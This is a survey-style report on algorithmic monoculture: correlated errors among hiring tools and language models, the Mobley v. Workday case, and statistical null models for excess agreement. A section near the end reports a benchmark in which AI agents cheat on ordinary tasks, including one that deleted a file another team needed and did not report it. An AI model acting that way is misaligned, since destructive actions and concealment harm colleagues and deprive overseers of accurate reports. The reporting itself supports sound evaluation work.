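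The objection they find most compelling is that a shared system may stop exploring. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform happen to scroll past a good candidate, the platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone. To study this, they model people who choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, nobody tries it again. They prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to identify the better option if several groups learn separately than if everyone shares the same record.

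Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. But in a simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems outperformed an ordinary shared one. An ensemble that began with all the firms' information made the best hires, and its results showed who the best candidates were about as well as the results of separate systems did. Real platforms also experiment on purpose. In research that Hedden and Raghavan cite, an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates it was uncertain about chose a more diverse group than algorithms that simply picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

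### When an answer does not use up a place

Hedden and Raghavan use film awards to illustrate a limit of the argument from a fixed number of jobs. Every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize than separate rankings would. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to reduce the problem, since few people would watch a ceremony if they already knew the winner. They see a similar pressure on users of generative AI, who want good content but also need to differ from their competitors.

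Their reasoning suggests that monoculture is more harmful in chatbots than in hiring, though they do not discuss chatbots' wrong answers or stereotypes. If a shared model misreads one patient's symptoms, no other patient gets a correct answer as a result, so when symptom checkers make the same errors, more people get a wrong answer from all of them. Similarly, a stereotyped character in one story does not make such characters rarer in other stories.

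Competition would help only users who benefit from being different. An advertising agency has a reason to reject a slogan that its competitors could also get, but a patient wants the right answer, not an unusual one. Burtch's study of Kaggle fits this distinction, since it found no clear convergence in approach, and an original approach can win a contest.

The result on exploration also applies more directly to generative AI than to hiring, because any number of people can follow the same recommendation. A chatbot that sends everyone to the same restaurant may never receive evidence that another is better. But how directly the result applies depends on whether places are limited, not on whether the tool is generative. Jobs are still scarce when a language model screens résumés, as several have done in experiments.

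### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit over Workday's hiring tools shows how hard it can be to establish that many employers share an algorithm. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that, according to the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024 and employers made over 27 million offers.

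Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and every employer rejected him, in some cases within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let a claim of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

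In May 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Workday argued that there was no common policy to challenge, because employers can switch off its AI features and the effects may vary between them. Lin answered that the group included only people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and that the AI system was a "unified policy" whose overall effect a court could test. At this stage, Mobley only had to make plausible allegations.

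In June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face nationwide claims under California law, as Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In September, the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions on behalf of other applicants.

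Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the three disputed features came from two companies and learned from different data, and that each employer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

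Even if thousands of employers use Workday's AI, it may not rank applicants the same way for all of them. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with a particular job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", so the same person could be a strong match for one job and a low match for another. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's AI learns from each employer's existing workforce, which Workday denies. If the plaintiffs are right, the AI could reproduce a different bias at each employer.

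Workday argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for Workday, because most applicants would report rejection or silence from both groups even if the AI lowered their chances. The plaintiffs' figures for 2024 show about one offer for every 13 applications. A better test would compare rejection rates by age for similar applicants, but according to Workday, the data that the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages.

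The lawsuit is about discrimination, so systemic exclusion alone would not win it. An algorithm that rejected the same people everywhere, but in equal proportions across protected groups, would have no disparate impact. The court's reasoning does resemble Creel's in one respect, because applicants seeking an order to stop the practice need to show that they could not compete on an equal footing, but not that they would otherwise have got the job.

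### Lotteries and combined scores

Creel's preferred alternative to monoculture is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. In the earlier example, ten firms with a shared ranking all interviewed the same ten people. Suppose each firm instead interviewed the top eight and picked two others at random from the remaining 92. About 26 people would get at least one interview. Each firm would be replacing its ninth and tenth choices with people who ranked lower on average. A lottery would not create jobs, but firms could learn from it about people whom the algorithm undervalues.

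Ensembles can improve the ranking, but they still produce only one, so whoever comes last has no other employer who might rank them higher. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that ensembles are practical. Competitors would have to combine their information, and asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

For chatbots, an ensemble could make the lack of variety worse. Choosing the answer that most models give may correct factual mistakes, but users who asked for a metaphor about time would nearly always get a comparison to a river.

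### Training models that fail on different people

Developers could also try to train several models that fail on different people, even with only one dataset. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this problem in *Monoculture Robust Learning* for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They aim to train several accurate models that rarely all make a mistake about the same person.

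The simplest method is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If a model trained on one part has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular person, the chance that three such models all do so is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But each model learns from less data, so keeping each one as accurate as before requires about three times as much data in total.

A second method is to train every model on all the data but with different random choices during training. This works if the mistakes depend mainly on those random choices. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods that are "pointwise replicable". With the same random choices, such a method almost always makes the same prediction about a given person, whichever sample of data it learns from. Let *q* be the chance that one model misjudges the person, and ρ the chance that two samples lead to different predictions. If *q*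 is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples:

chance that all *k* models misjudge the person ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

If *q* is 10% and ρ is 1%, the limit for five models is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. The result is surprising because replicability sounds like the opposite of variety. Making a method replicable takes a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

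Neither method can supply information missing from the training data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the sample includes nobody from the group, every model trained on it may reject the group's qualified members.

These methods would help most where places are unlimited. If five employers with a fixed number of jobs used models that failed on different people, an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer might be hired by another, and would take that job from somebody else. The employers might make better choices, but the number of people without work would not fall.

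Using different hiring products can have less benefit if they share a foundation model. Suppose half of all possible foundation models lead to a 20% chance of misjudging a certain person, and the other half never misjudge that person, for an average of 10%. Five products built on separately trained foundation models would all misjudge the person 1 time in 100,000. If all five were built on the same model, they would all misjudge the person 1 time in 6,250, which is 16 times as often.

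## Systems that fail on the same people and questions

The case against algorithmic monoculture assumes that systems with something in common make the same mistakes. Researchers have tested this by running several systems on the same people or questions and counting how often all of them fail. They have repeatedly found that the systems fail together more often than independent systems would. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from similarity between the systems and how much from cases that are hard for any system.

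### Shared data and shared models

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems are more likely to all fail the same people when they share components such as training data or a foundation model. They tested it with the ratio introduced earlier, which divides the share of people whom every system fails by the product of the systems' separate failure rates.

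Suppose two banks' models each misjudge 20% of applicants. If the errors were independent, both models would misjudge the same applicant in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If a test finds that this happens in 12% of cases, the ratio of observed to expected shared errors is 3.

The first experiments varied how much training data the models shared. Either all the models learned from the same records, or each learned from separate records drawn from the same source. The records came from German loan contracts and the US census. Each model had its own task; for example, one predicted whether a person had a job and another whether the same person had health insurance.

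Sharing records usually raised the ratio, although in some settings it made no difference or lowered it. The models' error rates were almost identical with and without shared records, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the change. A test for racial bias would not have revealed most of it either, because the ratio stayed close to 1 when Bommasani and colleagues calculated it for racial groups in the census data instead of individuals.

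Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. The researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were trained only on these photographs, while others were adapted from CLIP, an OpenAI model already trained on a much larger collection of images and text. The hypothesis predicts more shared failure among the models built on CLIP, but they had less. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models without CLIP all learned the same quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, that narrow dataset was itself a shared component.

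Among the models built on CLIP, those that kept all its parameters unchanged failed together more often than those that retrained them, as the hypothesis predicts. But in a similar test with text, a method that kept 99.92% of a foundation model's parameters unchanged produced about as much shared failure as one that retrained all of them. The number of shared parameters therefore seems to be a poor guide to how similarly two models behave.

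These experiments were small, and the models performed different tasks. A person could be failed twice if one model missed their earrings and another missed their necklace in the same photograph, perhaps because it was blurry.

### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined systems that companies were actually selling. They used stored predictions from nine systems by six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems recognized emotions in faces, three recognized spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. On all 11 sets of test cases, the three competing systems failed together more often than independent ones would have. The published error rates for three of the sets make it possible to calculate the ratio:

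| Test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio | Share of the best system's errors that the others also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 | 53% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |

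The ratio for FLUENT is more than 50 times the ratio for DIGIT, mainly because the systems made fewer errors on FLUENT. When errors are rare, independent systems would almost never all fail together, so even a few shared failures produce a very large ratio. The last column is easier to interpret. On both speech sets, when the best system failed a user, there was a better than even chance that the other two both failed that user as well.

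Improvements to one system did little for these users. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system gained a net 303 correct answers on a set of 12,000 texts. Among the texts that Baidu's and Google's systems both got wrong, it corrected 78 of its errors but made 78 new ones, so the number that all three got wrong did not change. On average across the 11 sets, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of those a system could have improved on, but only 10% of its improvements.

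Both findings could arise without any shared components, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose three systems each misunderstand 10% of recordings. A quarter of the recordings are noisy, and each system misunderstands 35% of those but only 1.7% of the rest. Even if the systems' errors are otherwise independent, all three fail on about 0.25 × 0.35³ = 1.1% of recordings, which is 11 times the 0.1% expected from their overall error rates.

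Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data. The model fit only if roughly a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times as hard as average. They consider this extreme, although it does not seem impossible for noisy recordings or ambiguous faces. They also checked difficulty directly, using a set of faces that ten people had labeled. The more these people disagreed about a face, the more often all three systems got it wrong. But all three systems also failed on some faces that nearly everyone agreed on.

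The researchers object to subtracting difficulty altogether. A case may be easy for people but hard for three systems that learned from similar data, and treating it as a hard case would remove the effect the researchers wanted to measure. They could not test the role of shared components because the companies revealed so little about how they built their systems.

Human experts also tend to fail on the same cases. In a set of 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists misjudged the same images more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and their errors coincided more than those of two AI models did. But the models' shared errors varied with skin tone. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed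 no significant difference by skin tone in how often their errors coincided beyond chance.

### When two language models are both wrong

These older systems chose from a short list of labels and did not generate text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question in more than 350 language models. Most of its evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

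For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. If two models have 20 wrongly answered questions in common and chose the same wrong answer on 12 of them, their agreement is 60%.

This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two models that rarely fail on the same question could still agree 100% of the time when they do. The measure does capture, however, the danger of false reassurance when a patient checks a dose with a second chatbot.

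On HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

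Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time. This would be easy to explain if one were a version of the other, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

To find out what makes models agree, the researchers estimated the separate effect of several characteristics. The last row of this table adds up their estimates for a pair in which each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average:

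| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two average models from different companies | 60% | 40% |
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same basic architecture (network design) | Not tested | +7.6 points |
| Both models more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

The effects of company and architecture support the component-sharing hypothesis, since models from the same company usually have more in common than models from different companies. But on HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. A buyer who picked the most accurate models from several companies to get independent opinions would therefore be choosing the ones most likely to share their remaining mistakes.

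Models may choose the same wrong answer partly because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If three quarters of all wrong answers went to the most tempting option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, models that erred independently would agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and that better models may prefer them. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because every model that gave the correct answer would appear to have made the same error. A later reanalysis of these results therefore focuses on the choice of baseline.

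Whatever its cause, the agreement creates a problem for developers who use one language model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers as the answer key, it marked other models' mistakes as correct wherever it had made the same ones. It therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

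### Twenty firms and sixty résumés

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. They had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of the applicants, or 15 people.

If a firm picks its 15 people at random, an applicant has a 75% chance of missing out. With 20 firms that choose independently, the chance of missing out everywhere is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The outcome was very different when the firms used language models:

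| How 20 firms choose whom to interview | Applicants with no interview | Number out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% | 0.2 on average |
| With randomly assigned language models | About 20% | About 12 |
| All with the same language model | 75% | 45 |

Using different models therefore prevented most, but far from all, of the exclusion that a single shared model would cause. Exclusion was only somewhat higher when all firms used models from the same developer, or when they all used the developers' latest models.

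Neither end of the table is a good standard for fair hiring. Choosing at random ignores qualifications, and if firms could perfectly identify the 15 best people for the job, every firm would choose them and reject the other 75% of applicants. Kim and colleagues point out that some of the 12 people whom the language models excluded may have been poor candidates.

To separate shared mistakes from shared good judgement, the researchers rated 450 résumé-job pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. For two average models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

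That figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating becomes part of both models' errors. If the human ratings and both models' ratings all contained the same amount of random error, and none of it were shared, the models' measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. Kim and colleagues note that such ratings are subjective, but they treat the human ratings as correct in their calculation.

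Exclusion from interviews also doesn't show how many people are excluded from work, since the number of jobs does not depend on who gets interviewed. The researchers therefore ran further simulations in which each firm hired one person and there were twice as many applicants as jobs. Of the arrangements with language models, a single shared model was the worst at getting the best applicants hired. The latest models were the best, apparently because their accuracy outweighed the similarity of their errors, which were more alike than those of randomly assigned models.

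A shared model did benefit people who could apply to only a few firms. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

### What a group of forecasters is worth

Combining several forecasts usually helps because some are too high and others too low. The more the forecasters' errors coincide, the less there is to gain. One way to express the loss is to calculate how many independent forecasters would do as well as the group:

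1. Suppose *N* forecasters have errors that average zero, each with variance σ² (the average squared error), and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation *r*.
2. The variance of the group's average error is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ², divided by *N*². This simplifies to σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N*.
3. The average error of *n* independent forecasters would have variance σ²/*n*.
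4. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, *n* = *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

If *r* is 0, the group counts as *N* members, and if *r* is 1, it counts as only one. For values in between, each added member helps less than the last, because *n* cannot exceed 1/*r*.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to ten copies of a small Llama model in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. The copies answered questions with two options, rather than predicting real events, and bet on their answers in a simulated market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a thousand copies would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy alone, and increasing the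 number of copies from 5 to 40 did not improve its accuracy.

Mixing models helped somewhat. In separate tests without a market, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from four different families. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training. They compared versions of Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate training stages. Preference training raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger model and from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller one. This is stronger evidence about how preference training affects repeated mistakes than the earlier experiments, which mostly measured variety in wording and ideas. But preference training also made the larger model's mistakes less frequent,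 raising its accuracy from 68% to 78%.

A low correlation is not always desirable either. Making the Llama model choose its words much more randomly cut the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%.

The figure of 1.4 may be too low for other kinds of questions. The questions used here came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which models may have learned from the same texts. Each question had only two options, so any two wrong answers were identical. The copies in the market could also see prices that reflected earlier bets, so they may have influenced one another. When copies of the same Llama model answered separately, the correlation was 0.59, which would make ten of them equivalent to about 1.6 independent copies.

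Spiro measured how strongly three models' errors correlated on 568 Metaculus questions about real events. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. Some of the events had happened before the models were trained, so the models might have known the answers, but the average was still 0.78 without the questions where this seemed likely. With an average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro reports.

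These correlations do not prove that the models share biases. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose 40% of events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them each independently give random forecasts around 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of each forecast is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance of the outcome is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The correlation between their errors is then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04) = 0.86, higher than any correlation in Spiro's study.

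The same problem affects Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research. That research used different questions, and error correlations depend on how predictable the questions are.

The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Combining their forecasts could not remove this bias, and the effective number doesn't reflect it because it is based on correlations, which are unaffected by average error. A more informative test would check whether the models depart from the Metaculus crowd's forecast in the same direction on the same questions, which would keep the outcome out of the calculation.

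### Different failure rates

Current models can differ widely in how often they fail. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

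According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same developer also differed, with Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheating in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

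Such differences limit how often a group of models can all fail on the same task, because that cannot happen more often than the best model fails. The models in any group that includes GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore all cheat on at most 0.8% of tasks. Switching to another model could greatly reduce cheating for a user of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

But as with the ten symptom checkers, failure rates alone do not show whether the systems fail on the same tasks. Suppose Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each attempted the same 1,000 tasks once and cheated at their measured rates, on 509 and 628 tasks. The number of tasks on which both cheated could be anywhere from 137, the amount by which 509 + 628 exceeds 1,000, to 509. If the two cheated independently, it would be about 320.

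An average over scenarios can also hide a concentrated problem. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% could mean that it cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the others. Another model that always cheated, but only in two scenarios, would have the same average whether or not they were the same two. If they were different, a company could give each model the tasks on which it doesn't cheat, but if they were the same, switching models wouldn't help with those tasks. Gray Swan could distinguish these cases by publishing results for each scenario, without revealing the tasks, which it keeps private so that they stay out of training data.

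## Deciding how much agreement is too much

To judge whether AI systems fail together too often, researchers compare how often they did with how often independent systems would have. The second rate can't be counted directly, so researchers have to construct it from a null model, a set of assumptions about how independent systems would behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the result depends on the choice of null model and on which AI models and questions are included. With different but reasonable choices, the same answers can look like a monoculture or like independent work.

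### Easy and hard questions

The simplest null model uses only accuracy. Suppose one model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly and another answers a share *q*. If they are independent, both are right on *pq* of the questions and both are wrong on (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Counting either outcome as agreement gives:

expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

For two models with 80% accuracy, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%.

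Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models, neither influencing the other, each answer every easy question correctly and 60% of the hard ones, for an average of 80%. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. A researcher who expected 68% agreement, based only on the 80% average, would wrongly conclude that the models were too similar.

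Researchers often divide the excess by the largest excess possible:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With 76% observed agreement and 68% expected agreement, the excess is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. If the null model included difficulty, expected agreement would be 76% and the excess would be zero.

### Two measures that treat all questions alike

Multiple-choice questions have several wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong without agreeing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to take this into account. For a question with *K* options, its expected agreement is:

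*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(*K* − 1)

Dividing by *K* − 1 assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option. With four options and 80% accuracy, expected agreement falls from 68% to about 65%. CAPA then expresses the excess with the same formula as before. Its full form uses the probabilities that models assign to the options, not just their final choices. Two models that split their probability 51% to 49% in opposite directions choose different answers, but CAPA treats them as nearly alike.

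Kim and colleagues' measure of shared errors counts only questions that both models got wrong and has a baseline of 1/(*K* − 1). Both measures therefore adjust for accuracy, but they assume that all questions are equally hard and that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

### Estimating difficulty from the answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze exams, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people who answer them at the same time. In the version that Jo and colleagues used, the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is:

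Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *bᵢ*)

The model's ability is *θ*, and *b* is higher for easier questions. The function Φ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, 1 becoming 84% and −1 becoming 16%. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model with ability 1 therefore has an 84% chance of success and a model with ability −1 has a 16% chance. If the question were easier, with *b* = 1, their chances would be 98% and 50%. *a* measures how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0, their chances would be 58% and 42%.

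A program searches for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. The researchers can then measure excess agreement in three steps:

1. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the predicted probability. The remainder is called the residual.
2. Calculate the correlation between two models' residuals across all the questions.
3. Treat a correlation near zero as agreement that the null model accounts for, and a positive one as excess.

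In the example with easy and hard questions, predicting 80% for every question leaves a residual correlation of 0.25, while predicting 100% for the easy questions and 60% for the hard ones leaves none.

### The same leaderboards with difficulty included

Jo and colleagues applied this method to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied, but selected slightly different sets of models, with 72 from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

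They compared four null models: Kim's, Goel's, a version of item response theory in which every question is equally hard, and the full version. For Goel's measure, they used only the models' final choices because they lacked the probabilities. They also treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing a correct option or not choosing a wrong one. The full version can therefore account for wrong options that many models choose. Using whole questions as items instead made little difference.

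The first three null models left many positive correlations. Including difficulty removed much of this apparent excess on both leaderboards. On HELM, the remaining correlations would suggest that the language models were independent, but on Hugging Face some structure remained. The results appear as colored grids without averages, so they show a large change but give no single figure for it.

Including difficulty can reverse the sign of the correlation for some pairs, partly for an arithmetic reason. The program fits each question's difficulty to the models' own answers, so the residuals on a question roughly cancel out. Suppose there were only two equally accurate models. The program would predict 50% on every question where they disagreed, leaving residuals of +0.5 and −0.5, and near certainty on every question where they agreed. Their residuals would have a correlation of about −1 even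 if the models were independent. With *m* models, the average correlation shifts by only about −1/(*m* − 1), or −0.014 for 72 models, so a small negative correlation is not evidence that two models tend to err on different questions.

### Objections to the difficulty explanation

Goel and colleagues had already considered the difficulty of the questions. They compared 130 models in five bands of accuracy, pairing only models from different families, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They then sorted the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, though slightly higher for the hardest questions.

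This answers the simplest version of the objection well, because similarity that came only from mixing easy and hard questions should mostly disappear among questions of similar difficulty. Tempting wrong options could still explain some of the similarity, since CAPA is calculated as if models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options at every level of difficulty. The check also averages over the bands of accuracy, so it does not directly test whether similarity still rises with accuracy when difficulty is held constant.

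*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for tempting options in another way. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one model is wrong on 36% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so both are wrong in 11.1% of the cases where either is. If wrong answers from other models coincide 60% of the time, the expected rate of identical errors is 11.1% × 0.6, or about 6.7%. Assuming three equally tempting wrong options would give 3.7%. This null model still uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions can make the excess agreement look larger than it is.

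Tieman and Markou's main result is harder to attribute to difficulty. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended requests of the kind that Jiang and colleagues used. A compression program shortens two texts more when they share phrases or structure. They then subtracted what the length of the answers and the frequency of each character would predict. Pairs that wrote more differently by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22, but it was negative on all ten tests. Questions that are hard for every model would not obviously cause pairs with similar writing to share more errors.

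Similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, did not help predict shared errors once the compression measure was taken into account. Two chatbots that give similar advice in different styles may therefore be less likely to share mistakes than two with a similar style.

### A null model that explains everything

A null model can also include too much. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, some null model accounts for all of it while treating the models as independent. They sort the questions into types according to which models answered them correctly. Two models need at most four types: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Within each type, they set a model's probability of success to 1 if it answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The null model then reproduces the data perfectly and leaves no agreement unexplained, but only because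 it restates the answers.

A series of null models lies between this extreme and the simplest one, and each can explain everything the previous one could and possibly more. Jo and colleagues built such a series by giving each model several abilities instead of one, so that a model could be good at one kind of question and bad at another. As the number of abilities rose from 1 to 64, the unexplained correlations fell towards zero on both leaderboards.

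That result is almost inevitable for HELM, because with 64 abilities the null model has 65 adjustable numbers for each question and only 72 answers to explain. On Hugging Face it has 65 numbers for 451 answers, so the decline there is more informative, but it still doesn't show whether the extra abilities reflect real skills or shared training.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much shared error a flexible null model can hide. In the study, 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, some of them enormous. When the researchers compared each model's repeated estimates with its own average for the same question, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The models would therefore appear independent under a null model that gave each one its own typical error on every question.

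But the models' typical errors were very similar. The correlation between two models' typical errors averaged 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. If the 15 models' biases had been independent, averaging the models would have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. Averaging actually produced no reduction (a factor of 1.00). The models tended to err in the same direction, which difficulty alone does not explain, because a hard question could lead some models to guess too high and others too low. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause either, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error per question by only 5.3%.

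### When similar models look independent

In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues examined how the choice of models affects the result. The method was least reliable when the models really were alike, because it attributed their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions.

Suppose a researcher tests ten copies of one model. On every question, either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The program estimates that the questions they got right are extremely easy and the ones they got wrong are extremely hard. Its predictions then leave residuals close to zero, so the ten copies show no excess agreement.

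Adding 90 independent models would expose the 10 copies, because the copies' residuals would rise and fall together. If 72 of the 90 correctly answer a question that all the copies fail, 72 of the 100 models are right, so the question can't be extremely hard. The program would predict a success rate of around 72%, and every copy would have a residual of about −0.72. On a question that all the copies and 72 of the others answer correctly, every copy's residual would be about +0.18.

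A second theorem describes this effect. When models and questions differ little, many combinations of ability and difficulty fit the answers almost equally well, so the data are not enough to tell which is right. The possible error in the estimates is inversely proportional to the square root of a measure of diversity, so halving the error takes about four times as much diversity.

The apparent independence of the HELM models could be an error of this kind. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two abilities, the HELM models still fell almost on a single line that followed overall accuracy. They conclude that this set of models is too narrow to settle whether there is a monoculture.

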